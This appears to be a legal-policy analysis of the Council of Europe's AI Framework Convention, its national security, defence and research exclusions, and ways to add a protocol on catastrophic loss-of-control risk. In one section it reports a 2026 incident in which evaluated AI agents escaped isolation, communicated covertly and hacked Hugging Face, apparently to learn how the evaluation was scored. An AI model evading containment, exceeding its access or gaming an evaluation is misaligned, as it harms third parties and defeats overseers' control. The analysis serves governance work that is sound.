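CINGO's argument works well for surveillance, where a government restricts somebody's privacy on purpose and a judge can ask whether it had a good enough reason, but less well for catastrophic risk. If a model escapes from an intelligence agency's computers, the agency has not restricted anyone's rights in pursuit of an aim, so there is nothing for a judge to weigh. A rule requiring the agency to test the model and contain it properly would have helped. A protocol on catastrophic risk therefore needs something other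 than CINGO's two alternatives, and it may be easier to negotiate, because a safety rule does not require a court to decide whether an intelligence operation was justified.

Governments have said less in public about their reasons. The most plausible reason is secrecy. Article 16 of the Convention requires documentation and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights a system may affect, and an agency that consulted the targets of its surveillance would reveal it to them. Option A in the December draft listed foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence among the activities the clause would protect. Another likely reason is that governments with large intelligence services might not have signed without an exemption.

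The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) sets out the EU's constitutional reason for the national security exclusion. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so the Union can't take on international duties in that field by itself.

These are good reasons to keep information from the public and to leave the subject to national governments, but they do not justify a government having no safety rules at all. An agency can keep its model's existence secret from everyone outside the government and still test whether the model can copy itself onto other computers.

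A protocol that reopened the question would still meet resistance from the EU. The same decision describes security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention", which goes further than Article 3(2), and instructs the Commission not to discuss them at the Conference of the Parties. The decision is more flexible about later agreements, for which the EU is to reconsider how powers are divided between the Union and its member states. If a protocol touched on national security, the member states would probably have to join in their own right.

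### Systems with both civilian and security uses

Under the Convention's explanatory report, the national security exemption applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to protecting national security interests. Dual-use systems stay within the Convention insofar as they are intended for other purposes. If the exemption instead applied to any system that an intelligence agency found useful, it would cover nearly every frontier model. Ordinary police work also stays within the Convention, unless national security is at stake.

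Suppose a company trains a model and sells it to hospitals, and an intelligence agency then adapts a copy to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. The Convention covers the sales to hospitals but not the agency's adaptation or use of its copy. The original training is harder to classify, because it served both customers and nobody can apply safety rules to only half of it. The sensible reading is that the rules apply to all of the training, since the hospitals' model can't be safe unless its training was.

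But the rule depends on the system's intended use. A government that had paid for the training could claim it had always wanted the model for its agency, and that selling it to hospitals was an afterthought. This is close to the difficulty Japan raised in 2022, and the commentary does not resolve it.

The commentary on defence contains no dual-use rule. The same reasoning ought to apply when the second customer is an army rather than an intelligence agency, but a Party could argue that the drafters deliberately limited the rule to national security. Article 3(4) also refers to "matters relating to" defence, whereas every earlier draft that excluded defence referred to AI systems used for defence purposes. Read broadly, the final wording covers a commercial model simply because an army has bought it. A protocol should expressly rule out that reading.

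### How firm the Statute's limit on defence is

Article 1(d) has not prevented the Council of Europe from working on war. In May 2023 it set up the Register of Damage for Ukraine, an office in The Hague that records claims for loss, injury and damage caused by Russia's aggression since 24 February 2022. In June 2025 it signed an agreement with Ukraine to create a special tribunal for the crime of aggression, which is meant to try the leaders responsible for the decision to go to war. Both projects concern national defence in the everyday sense, since the first deals with harm such as missile strikes and the second with the order to invade a neighbour.

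The likely explanation is that both projects deal with legal responsibility for a war. Neither limits the weapons a member state may build. Babická and Giacomin similarly place military spending, weaponry, alliances and the conduct of operations outside the organisation's powers, and human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law inside them, even where the subject is defence. As they point out, the ECHR lets states suspend some rights in wartime, which would make little sense if the ECHR did not apply to war. In *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom had not properly investigated the deaths of Iraqi civilians in Basra while British forces controlled the city.

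The Statute of the Council of Europe left states free to write a narrower defence exclusion than the absolute one in Article 3(4). The modernised Convention 108, the data-protection treaty, may be better evidence of this than anything to do with Ukraine. It covers personal data that governments process for defence purposes, and it allows exceptions only if they are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. The July 2023 draft of the AI Convention took a similar approach.

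One weakness of the Ukrainian precedents is that Russia had ceased to be a member in March 2022, so other members could support the register and the tribunal without exposing their own armed forces to new rules. Members can also decline to join the register, because it is a partial agreement. A government asked to submit its own military AI to Council of Europe rules would immediately invoke Article 1(d). It would be right to do so if the rule concerned how to test an autonomous weapon, because such a rule would regulate weaponry.

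The exclusions prevent a protocol from regulating what armies do with AI, but leave it much more room to regulate civilian companies that sell to armies. Excluding military AI leaves out a real danger, because a model that escapes from a military laboratory is just as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. But most leading frontier developers are civilian companies, so a protocol that covered their models would cover much of the problem.

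### Why the research exclusion matters most for loss of control

Most of the harms that the drafters discuss happen when somebody uses a finished system. A biased hiring tool harms nobody until an employer uses it, so it is reasonable not to regulate its developers until then. This reasoning does not hold for loss of control, because modern AI models take actions on computers long before release. During training, developers have them attempt tasks and reward success. Testers ask them to do dangerous things to find out whether they can. Then the company's staff give them real work and access to real systems. A model able to escape could do so at any of these stages.

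According to the explanatory report, a system that results from excluded research must in principle comply with the Convention once it is available for use, and this requirement extends to its design and development. This is a decent safeguard for a hiring tool, because the developer knows that the rules will eventually apply to the earlier work. It does not address a model that escapes before release, because the company may then never release it, in which case the requirement would not take effect.

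The scope of the research exclusion also depends on what "made available for use" means. The phrase appears beside "supply" in the drafters' list of lifecycle stages, which suggests handing a system over to someone else. On that reading, a company could have thousands of employees rely on a model internally for a year and still call it research. The better reading is that a model is available for use when people are using it for their work, whoever employs them. The text does not settle the question, which matters more because the states dropped "otherwise used" from the exception.

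The exception for risky testing is also circular. Whether a test could interfere with anyone's rights depends on what the model can do and how well the company has contained it, which is what the test is supposed to find out. A company that has never looked for dangerous capabilities can honestly say that it knows of no potential for interference. Babická and Giacomin similarly complain that the Convention does not explain how to identify potentially harmful activities.

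There is a good argument for excluding research, but it justifies exempting small models and keeping the paperwork light, not exempting the handful of companies training the world's most capable models. Universities run many AI projects that threaten nobody, and it would be unreasonable to make every doctoral student file a risk assessment. Heavy rules on testing could also make the world less safe if companies responded by testing less.

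### The Hugging Face incident under Article 3

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). According to METR, the main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

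Suppose that the United States had ratified the Convention and had chosen to apply its principles and obligations to private developers in full.

The defence exclusion would probably not apply. A company's evaluation of its own agents does not become a matter of national defence just because armies are interested in hacking. If the Pentagon had commissioned the same evaluation for a military programme, the exclusion would probably apply, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in.

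A government would have a stronger case under the national security exemption. It could argue that it needs to know how well AI models can attack computer networks, that such evaluations tell it this, and that the exemption covers private companies. The best response is the dual-use rule. OpenAI sells its models to the public and has commercial reasons for measuring what they can do, so the evaluation was at least partly for purposes unrelated to national security. However, the American government would decide this first, and it would have an interest in the result.

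If the agents were running on a model that OpenAI had already released, the research exclusion would not apply and the Convention would cover the evaluation. If the model was unreleased, the Convention would cover the evaluation only if OpenAI had carried it out in a way that had the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

With hindsight, the evaluation clearly had that potential, because the agents broke into another company's systems, where they could have reached people's private data. But the agents were supposed to be isolated. If the test is what the company believed at the time, the exclusion would have applied until the agents got out, and the duty to assess the risk would have begun too late to be useful. The Convention covered the evaluation from the start if the test is instead what could have happened. This second reading is more faithful to the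 word "potential", which does not depend on anyone's beliefs, and it puts the risk of poor containment on the company, which is the only one able to do anything about it. However, the explanatory report does not require Parties to adopt this reading.

Suppose OpenAI had noticed the message board on 10 July and shut the evaluation down. Over a thousand agents that should have been isolated would have been communicating without permission, which is a serious warning about loss of control, but nobody outside the company would have been harmed. A government could easily conclude that the test never had the potential to interfere with anyone's rights because it stayed inside the company. The research exclusion would then keep the warning outside the Convention, while the accident that actually followed would probably be covered. A protocol on catastrophic risk especially needs to cover such warnings,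 because they would let governments prevent the next accident.

The position in the EU would be no clearer. The AI Act, through which the EU applies the Convention, also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is doubtful whether an evaluation counts as such testing if it was supposed to stay in an isolated environment and did not.

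### Options for a drafter

A drafter has roughly four options for each exclusion: leave it alone, narrow it according to the purpose of the activity, keep it but require equivalent national rules, or keep it but require confidential reporting.

The research exclusion is the one most worth narrowing, because the protocol would otherwise miss many of the cases people want it to cover. The protocol could provide that the exclusion does not apply to frontier models, and that a developer counts as making a model available for use when anyone, including its own staff, uses it for a purpose other than testing. The first clause would bring the training and testing of frontier models under the protocol, and the second would settle whether the exclusion covers internal deployment, including for other models. Leaving the exclusion unchanged would be easier to negotiate, since the first clause would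 require states to define a frontier model, and companies would dispute the definition and might design around it.

Requiring equivalent national rules for research would avoid some of that argument, but some Parties would probably present voluntary promises as equivalent, given how the Convention treats private companies. Confidential reporting to a national authority would protect trade secrets and capture warnings such as the message board, but it would leave every other country dependent on that authority's competence. Confidential reporting works better alongside a narrower exclusion than in place of one.

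A protocol could narrow the national security exemption by borrowing a word from the AI Act, which exempts systems placed on the market or used "exclusively" for national security purposes, as the Council of the European Union notes in its decision. This would turn the dual-use rule from commentary into binding law, and the EU could hardly object to wording from its own legislation. But a model built only for an intelligence agency would still be exempt, and governments would have a reason to build more such models. If the protocol left the exemption as it is, more states might join, but a government could use the exemption to keep its riskiest work outside the protocol.

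Models built only for intelligence agencies would be better suited to equivalent national rules. A state would undertake to test and contain them to the protocol's standard, and a domestic body with security clearance would check that it did. Such rules are plausible, since the American government issued a *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* in October 2024 that prohibited some uses of AI and required risk assessments for others. Other Parties could not verify that the state followed its rules, and a later government could withdraw them, so the undertaking would rest largely on trust. Confidential reports to other Parties would reduce the need for trust, but intelligence agencies rarely tell foreign governments about their accidents, and a duty that everybody ignored could discredit the rest of the protocol.

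The Council of Europe's Statute leaves fewer options for defence. A binding duty to have equivalent rules for military AI, or to report on it even in confidence, would probably exceed the organisation's powers. If states tried to include one, they could spend years arguing about Article 1(d) of the Statute and lose governments that would otherwise have joined. Leaving the exclusion unchanged is safer, but it gives companies a reason to describe their commercial models as defence projects.

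The 1997 Joint Convention on nuclear waste, negotiated through the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests a compromise. It generally excludes waste in military programmes until that waste passes permanently into exclusively civilian ones, and its preamble recognises that states should manage the excluded waste according to the same objectives. An AI protocol could likewise cover a military model from the day someone adapts it for civilian use, which would partly answer the International Commission of Jurists' 2022 objection. It could also state that a civilian developer keeps its duties when it sells to an army. Neither clause would help if a model escaped while still under military control. To cover that case, states would need a treaty from an organisation whose statute does not exclude national defence, as Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's does.

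## Choosing between an amendment, a protocol and a softer instrument

Governments that wanted to bring unreleased frontier models under the Convention could amend it, add a protocol to it, agree on a non-binding recommendation, or set up a body for practical cooperation that needs no treaty. These options differ most in which governments can block them.

### Amending the Convention

Under Article 28, any Party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties may propose an amendment. The Conference gives its opinion on proposals from a Party or the Committee, and the Committee decides whether to approve the text. Every Party must then accept the amendment, which takes effect on the thirtieth day after the last acceptance arrives.

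Suppose the Convention has twelve Parties, and eleven accept an amendment that ends the research exclusion for frontier models. The twelfth Party's government loses an election, and its successor never puts the amendment before parliament. Although no Party has objected, the exclusion stays in place for all twelve.

The AI Convention could have included a less fragile amendment rule, like the one in the modernised Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty. That treaty allows for amendments that take effect after three years unless a Party objects. One objection is still enough to hold up such an amendment, but a Party cannot delay it just by failing to act.

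The drafters did not expect anyone to use Article 28 for a change this large. The explanatory report describes the procedure as mainly for relatively minor procedural and technical changes, and suggests amending protocols for major ones. But an amending protocol normally needs ratification by every party too, which "is constraining and can take a long time", according to the Council of Europe Treaty Office's *Guide to procedures applicable to the daily management of acts* (2020). The advantage is that only one version of the treaty is in force at a time.

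Protocol No. 14 to the ECHR shows how one state can delay a protocol that every party must ratify, even one that reforms court procedure and threatens no company's business. The members adopted it in 2004 to help the European Court of Human Rights with its backlog of cases. Every member except Russia had ratified it by the end of 2006, but it did not enter into force until June 2010, after Russia ratified it. In the meantime the backlog became so serious that the other members had to find a way to apply parts of the protocol provisionally.

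Amendment would be easiest in the Convention's first months. The Convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, and if those five states were the only Parties, only they would have to accept an amendment. But every state that joined afterwards would be joining the amended treaty. The United States and Japan could then join only by ratifying a stricter treaty than the one they had signed, and both would probably stay out.

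The Treaty Office also describes revised conventions, where states write a whole new treaty and leave the old one in force for those that prefer it. Both a revised convention and an additional protocol keep a single state from blocking the change, but a protocol leaves much less to renegotiate.

### The legal basis for an additional protocol

A reluctant Party can stay out of an additional protocol but cannot stop the others from concluding one. Some Council of Europe treaties have an article providing for protocols. The 1997 Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, for example, allows protocols that develop its principles in specific fields. The AI Convention has no such article, but its preamble refers to further instruments, and Article 23(2)(b) provides for the Parties to consult periodically to consider supplementing or amending the Convention. In their commentary on Article 23, the drafters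 explain the Conference's role in amendments but do not discuss supplementation.

The Framework Convention has no article on protocols. Its provision for the parties to consult on possible supplementation or amendment is a thin basis for one, but it is enough. The Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, has a similarly worded provision and no article on protocols, and it now has two protocols. States can make a new treaty without authorisation in an existing one. The Committee of Ministers gets its role from Article 15(a) of the Statute of the Council of Europe, which requires it to consider action to further the organisation's aim, "including the conclusion of conventions or agreements".

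Article 23(2)(b) is mainly useful politically, because once the Convention is in force, a Party can put a protocol on the Conference's agenda without first arguing that the subject belongs there.

### How a protocol would get adopted

The Council of Europe says a proposal can come from its steering and monitoring committees, ministers meeting at specialised conferences, the Parliamentary Assembly, or the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities. The Committee of Ministers then decides whether to add the work to the organisation's programme. If it does, a committee of government experts writes the protocol and a draft explanatory report, the Assembly gives its opinion, and the Committee of Ministers adopts the text and decides when and where to open it for signature.

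Under a 1993 Council of Europe resolution, the Committee of Ministers can adopt a treaty and open it for signature with two thirds of the votes cast, as long as this is also a majority of all the representatives entitled to sit on the Committee. If all 46 members vote, 31 must vote in favour. If some abstain, 24 votes in favour can be enough, provided that no more than 12 members vote against.

EU members hold 27 of the 46 votes. If they voted together, they could block any protocol, because the other 19 members fall short of a majority. They could not adopt one if every other member voted against it, but they would need only four more votes. The EU's position therefore matters more than any single government's, including that of the UK, which hosts a leading frontier developer and could be outvoted.

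The United States, Canada and Japan have no vote on the Committee of Ministers, so under the rules its members could adopt a protocol that all three disliked. In practice, negotiators in Strasbourg look for consensus, and the members would have little reason to override the American government's objections to a text meant mainly to reach American companies.

### The mandate of the committee that would write it

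The job would most naturally fall to CDNET, the successor to the committee that negotiated the Convention. In the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), the ministers make CDNET the Convention's custodian until the Conference of the Parties exists. The mandate covers 2026 and 2027 and lists eleven deliverables. Several are further parts of HUDERIA, the risk-assessment method, and none is a binding instrument.

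The mandate of the earlier committee, the CAI, for 2024 and 2025 still included the additional instruments for specific sectors that the ministers had foreseen in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention* (2024) reproduces that mandate. The ministers did not carry the clause on additional instruments over into CDNET's mandate. The CAI produced the Convention and HUDERIA but no sectoral instrument. On its *Former committees* page, the Council of Europe mentions only those two tasks and describes the work as completed.

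Any member government could ask CDNET to assess a catastrophic-risk protocol under the committee's current mandate. The ministers have told CDNET to assess needs and propose common responses, including new standards. They have also told it to examine the conventions it is responsible for in line with a 2013 decision, in which they instructed steering committees to assess "the necessity or advisability of drafting amendments or additional protocols". Before drafting could begin, the ministers would have to change CDNET's mandate or create a separate committee.

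Governments would also have to find time to negotiate a protocol. CDNET's mandate provides for two three-day plenary meetings a year, or twelve days in all for eleven deliverables. The CAI needed ten meetings to negotiate the Convention. If governments wait for CDNET's report on strategic vision, which is due on the last day of the mandate, drafting can't start before 2028. The Convention took about two and a half years from the CAI's first meeting to the signing ceremony, and at that pace a protocol would open for signature in the middle of 2030. This forecast assumes that the ministers don't change the mandate earlier, which they have the power to do.

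The United States, Canada and Japan may send representatives to CDNET, without a vote and at their own expense. Its mandate also admits any other state that the ministers invite to take part in negotiations. The non-member states that helped negotiate the Convention could therefore also take part in negotiating a protocol.

### Whether a protocol can go beyond the Convention's purpose

A protocol can go further than its parent treaty and even forbid something the treaty allows. Article 2 of the ECHR expressly permits courts to impose death sentences. Protocol No. 6, which opened for signature in 1983, abolished the death penalty in peacetime for the states that ratified it, while the rest stayed under the old rule. A catastrophic-risk protocol that applied to unreleased models would depart much less from Article 3(3) of the Framework Convention.

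The general law of treaties also allows some parties to modify a treaty among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties keep their rights, and the change is compatible with the treaty's purpose. If five governments agreed to make their own companies test unreleased models, a sixth party would not lose any rights. According to the AI Convention's drafters, Article 22's provision on wider protection also applies to future binding treaties.

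The Council of Europe's own remit, set out in Article 1 of its Statute, is broader than the explanatory report suggests. Article 1 provides for agreements on economic, social, cultural, scientific and legal matters as well as human rights, and excludes only defence. Members have used it to make treaties on wildlife, film co-production and safety at football matches. A protocol on keeping AI systems under human control could therefore be lawful without being presented as a human-rights measure.

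It would be sensible to ground the protocol in human rights, because governments will ask why the subject belongs in a protocol to this treaty. An AI model that runs on rented servers and has so far harmed nobody seems the hardest case for a human-rights text. The drafters of the 1998 protocol on cloning (discussed below) faced a similar difficulty, because nobody had yet cloned a human being, so there were no victims. They banned cloning on the basis of human dignity. A drafter could similarly rely on the right to life to require safeguards before anyone has died.

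### Starting before the Convention is in force

Neither Article 28 nor the Conference of the Parties can be used until the Convention is in force. The ministers can adopt a protocol before then, and they have opened protocols to treaties that were not yet in force. The cloning protocol to the Oviedo Convention opened almost two years before that convention entered into force. The first protocol to the Cybercrime Convention, on racist and xenophobic material, opened in January 2003, while the Convention entered into force only in July 2004, according to the Council of Europe.

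The organisation's model clauses, which drafters may adapt, fit this approach. They open an additional protocol to all signatories of the parent treaty, so a government that had signed the AI Convention but not yet ratified it could sign the protocol. But the protocol could not enter into force before the Convention. Under the model clauses, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and each of those five states must also be bound by the Convention. The Convention has the same threshold, so the states that brought the protocol into force would also bring the Convention into force if it were not already.

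It seems better to start the expert work on a protocol now and decide later whether to open the text for signature. There is a decent case for waiting, because a government close to ratifying the Convention may hesitate when it hears that a stricter text is coming, even though it could ignore the protocol. Experience with the Convention might also reveal gaps that nobody can see yet. But each Party has two years to submit its first report, and governments that waited for those reports before drafting would lose most of a decade if they then worked at the usual speed.

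### Joining or leaving the protocol alone

A state could not normally join the protocol without joining the Convention. According to the Treaty Office, a state may sign a protocol only if it has signed the parent treaty or signs it at the same time, and the same applies to ratification. This would normally exclude any government willing to accept narrow rules on dangerous models but not a general human-rights treaty on AI.

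The United Nations has been more flexible. The United States signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 and has never ratified it, but in 2002 it ratified two of the Convention's optional protocols, on child soldiers and on the sale of children. Those protocols are open to states that have only signed the parent treaty. The Council of Europe's model clauses are not binding, so a drafter could copy this arrangement for frontier AI. The protocol would then need its own definition of an AI system and its own provisions on meetings and reports, because the Convention's would not apply to states outside it, and it would start to look like a separate treaty. The ministers might also dislike a precedent that let governments accept only the part of a human-rights treaty that suited them.

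Article 35 makes it too easy to leave the Convention, requiring only a little over three months' notice. The model clauses let drafters set a longer notice period for a protocol, such as twelve months. That would be wise, because the protocol's rules are meant to hold when a company is about to train a dangerous model. But under the same clauses, a state that leaves the Convention automatically leaves the protocol. A government could therefore leave both in about three months by denouncing the Convention. To prevent this, the protocol would have to provide that its duties continue for the full twelve months even if the state leaves the Convention.

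### What earlier protocols show

The Council of Europe has enough experience with protocols to give some idea of how fast they move and how many states join.

| Protocol | Parent in force | Protocol opened | Protocol in force | Ratifications at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning (Oviedo Convention) | December 1999 | January 1998 | March 2001 | About two dozen |
| First cybercrime protocol, on racism and xenophobia | July 2004 | January 2003 | March 2006 | About 35 |
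| Second cybercrime protocol, on electronic evidence | July 2004 | May 2022 | Not by then | 2 of the 5 needed |
| Protocol amending Convention 108 | October 1985 | October 2018 | Not by then | Just over 30 of the 38 needed |

The cloning protocol is the precedent that supporters of a catastrophic-risk protocol would most like to repeat, because it shows that a Council of Europe treaty can follow a scientific shock very quickly. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol that November and opened it for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998, less than a year after the announcement.

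It helped that the cloning ban fits into one sentence, which prohibits any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another. Everyone understood what that meant, and the ban needed no technical annex or testing regime. Hardly anyone wanted to clone people, and no government was counting on cloning for economic growth. Frontier AI differs on all these points. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and armies want it. A rule on loss of control would also need a way to tell which models are dangerous.

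The cloning protocol's uptake is less encouraging than its speed. The United Kingdom, where scientists had cloned Dolly, never signed the Oviedo Convention, so it could not join the protocol, though it banned reproductive cloning by its own law in 2001. Germany also stayed out. A frontier-AI protocol could end up in the same position, with two dozen Parties and none of the countries where the leading companies work. That would not be tolerable for AI, although it was for cloning because most of the absent countries had no wish to allow cloning anyway.

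Some negotiators wanted the Cybercrime Convention to criminalise racist propaganda online, but others, including the United States, objected on grounds of free speech. The negotiators moved the subject to what became the Convention's first protocol. The United States then ratified the Convention but has never signed the protocol. This suggests that a separate protocol on catastrophic risk need not deter states from joining the parent treaty. But if the American government objects to rules on frontier AI, moving them into an optional protocol would let other states proceed while leaving American companies' obligations unchanged.

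The Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention is a closer precedent for frontier AI in one respect, because it reaches private companies. It lets authorities in one country obtain information about an internet user directly from a company in another. Government experts drafted it between September 2017 and May 2021, and it opened for signature in May 2022. Dozens of states signed it, but only Serbia and Japan had ratified it by the end of 2024.

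That is a poor result for a text that prosecutors had asked for. The experts worked under a treaty that was more than a decade old, with a committee of its parties and members around the world, and each government stood to gain evidence from the others. A catastrophic-risk protocol would have none of these advantages at the start. A government would have to restrict its own companies, and the benefit would mostly be the prevention of disasters in countries that might not have joined. The delay is partly due to domestic law, because states have to change their rules on evidence before they can ratify. States would also have to pass laws for a frontier-AI protocol, unless they already had something like the EU's AI Act.

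The 2018 protocol to Convention 108 is an amending protocol, so it belongs with the first option in this section. It was slow to prepare and ratify. Its preamble (Council of Europe, 2018) refers to a resolution that justice ministers adopted in Istanbul in November 2010, nearly eight years before the protocol opened for signature. Twenty-one states signed on the first day, but ratification took much longer. To prevent a holdout from blocking the protocol, the drafters allowed it to enter into force after five years with 38 ratifications, for those 38 states only. At the end of 2024, more than six years after it opened for signature, it had still not reached that number.

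The wait was tolerable for data protection because the old treaty remained in force and the EU had passed its own strict law in 2016. Eight years is a long time in frontier AI, about twice the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A text that took that long to write would probably regulate a kind of system that companies no longer built. Any protocol will face some version of this problem, so it should leave technical details such as thresholds to an annex that states can update without ratifying it again. The Treaty Office describes such annexes in other treaties, where a committee of the parties can adopt changes that take effect unless enough states opt out.

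### Recommendations

A recommendation takes months instead of years and needs no parliament's approval. Two bodies could issue one.

The Committee of Ministers may make recommendations to member governments and ask them what they have done in response. Under the Statute, a recommendation formally requires a unanimous vote, which is more than the ministers need for a treaty, but since 1994 they have informally agreed not to insist on unanimity. The Committee could recommend that governments have frontier models tested before internal deployment and tell each other about serious incidents. The recommendation would be addressed only to the 46 members, which do not include the United States.

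In April 2020 the ministers adopted a soft instrument on AI, a recommendation on the human-rights impacts of algorithmic systems, which the Convention's drafters later took into account. Soft texts can help prepare for a treaty in this way. But members still went on to negotiate the treaty, which suggests that they did not think the recommendation was enough.

The Conference of the Parties will be able to make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the Convention. The Council of Europe explains that these will not be legally binding, but that they may suggest interpretations of legal terms and that Parties should take them into account in good faith. For example, the Conference could recommend that Parties treat a model as "available for use" under Article 3(3) once the developer's own staff are using it for their work. This would bring a good deal of internal deployment within the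 Convention without a new treaty.

The weight of a non-binding recommendation on internal deployment would depend on which Parties had agreed to it. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice considered the resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, which are also non-binding. It accepted that resolutions adopted by consensus or unanimous vote may help in interpreting the whaling treaty, but refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreement about what the treaty meant. The recommendation would therefore carry the most weight if every Party backed it, and a single Party that hosted a frontier developer could weaken it considerably by voting no.

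Interpretation also has limits. The Conference could clarify an unclear phrase, but it could not declare that the research exclusion never applies to frontier models, because the text plainly excludes research on unreleased systems that nobody is using. It also could not create a duty to run a particular test, and it cannot do anything until the Convention is in force and the Conference has met.

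### An enlarged partial agreement

The Council of Europe has one more instrument, the partial agreement, which lets some members run a joint activity within the organisation while others stay out. If non-member countries also take part, it becomes an enlarged partial agreement. The Committee of Ministers creates it by resolution, so despite its name it is not a treaty. The resolution needs the same majority as opening a treaty for signature, and only the participating states pay for the activity.

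The EUR-OPA Major Hazards Agreement has the most relevant subject. The ministers set it up in 1987 for cooperation on natural and technological disasters, and its members have included Algeria, Lebanon and Morocco. It works through meetings of ministers and a network of specialised centres for research and training on hazards such as earthquakes. An equivalent for frontier AI could pay for a shared testing centre, run joint exercises for a loss of control, and keep a list of people to call when a model escapes. It would be worth having, and governments could set it up within a year or two.

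Governments can also use an agreement of this kind to evaluate one another, as well as to pool knowledge. The Council of Europe's *Resolution (99) 5 establishing the Group of States against corruption (GRECO)* (1999) lists representatives of the seventeen states that founded GRECO, whose members evaluate one another's efforts against corruption. The United States joined in 2000, a rare case of the American government accepting regular examination by a Council of Europe body. GRECO examines its members against standards in the Council of Europe's anti-corruption treaties and a set of principles. No such standards exist yet for frontier AI, so an evaluation body would have to begin by writing them.

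At least a third of the members, currently sixteen, must take part in a new agreement unless the ministers decide otherwise. The agreement starts with a trial period of up to three years, after which the ministers decide whether to dissolve it. A small group of governments with frontier developers would need an exception to set one up by themselves, and a body that had quietly prevented some accidents might struggle to prove its worth in three years.

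Its main weakness is that it obliges no member to regulate companies. A member could pay its share, send experts to every exercise, and still let a developer run an untested model on computers with internet access. Leaving it would take longer than leaving the Convention, though members would have little reason to leave because they have promised so little. A state that gives notice before 1 June leaves at the end of that year, and one that gives notice later leaves at the end of the next, so the wait is always at least seven months.

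### Which instrument to use first

Only an additional protocol can create binding duties on frontier AI without giving every Party a veto. Judging by earlier protocols, it would probably take at least five years to enter into force, and the softer instruments are useful mostly for what they could do before then.

The 2015 protocol on foreign terrorist fighters shows how to combine a protocol with a softer instrument. It requires states to name contact points, available at all hours, for exchanging police information about suspected fighters. The protocol opened for signature in October 2015. In May 2016, before it was in force, the ministers called on governments to name the contact points anyway, and the Council of Europe then invited them to do so. Governments could likewise name contacts for AI incidents on the day they sign a frontier-AI protocol. A partial agreement could start even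 sooner, and its testing centre would give the protocol's drafters some evidence about which tests work.

Governments that start with the soft options may stop there. A minister who has opened a testing centre can tell parliament that the problem is being dealt with, and the companies will agree with her. It would be safer for the Committee of Ministers to order the drafting of a protocol, with a deadline, in the same decision that sets up the centre, so that the drafters can still use the centre's first results.

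## Writing the protocol's obligations

A committee drafting the protocol would have to decide which models it covers, what developers must do with them, and how governments will enforce those obligations. It could copy much from the rules on severe risks from frontier AI that the EU and three American states have written since 2024.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how a developer can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

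California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely modelled on the other two.

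### Which models to cover

A drafter can define the covered models by the computing power used to train them, by what they can do, or by letting an authority designate them. The EU's AI Act uses all three methods. A model has systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 51* adds that the Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (2025).

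SB 53 uses compute alone to determine which models it covers. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and officials cannot add a model below it. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The law also covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to pass the threshold, so it can apply before the model exists. The heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

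Compute is an attractive measure because a company knows how much it plans to use before training starts, but it is an unreliable guide to danger. The leading American developers rarely publish figures for their newest models, so the best-documented examples are slightly old. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four times the threshold. V3 did better than Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, yet the EU's presumption covered only Llama. SB 53's threshold would have covered neither model.

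This can also happen within one company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

Training compute also doesn't indicate how a company will use the model. A developer can run one copy of a model or a thousand without changing its training compute, and the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents working together.

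A capability test would avoid these mistakes, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. If the protocol applied only once a model had shown that it could copy itself onto other computers, its duties would begin about when the model became able to escape. It seems best to base the duties that apply before training on compute, and those that apply afterward on measured capability. Designation would cover models that both methods miss.

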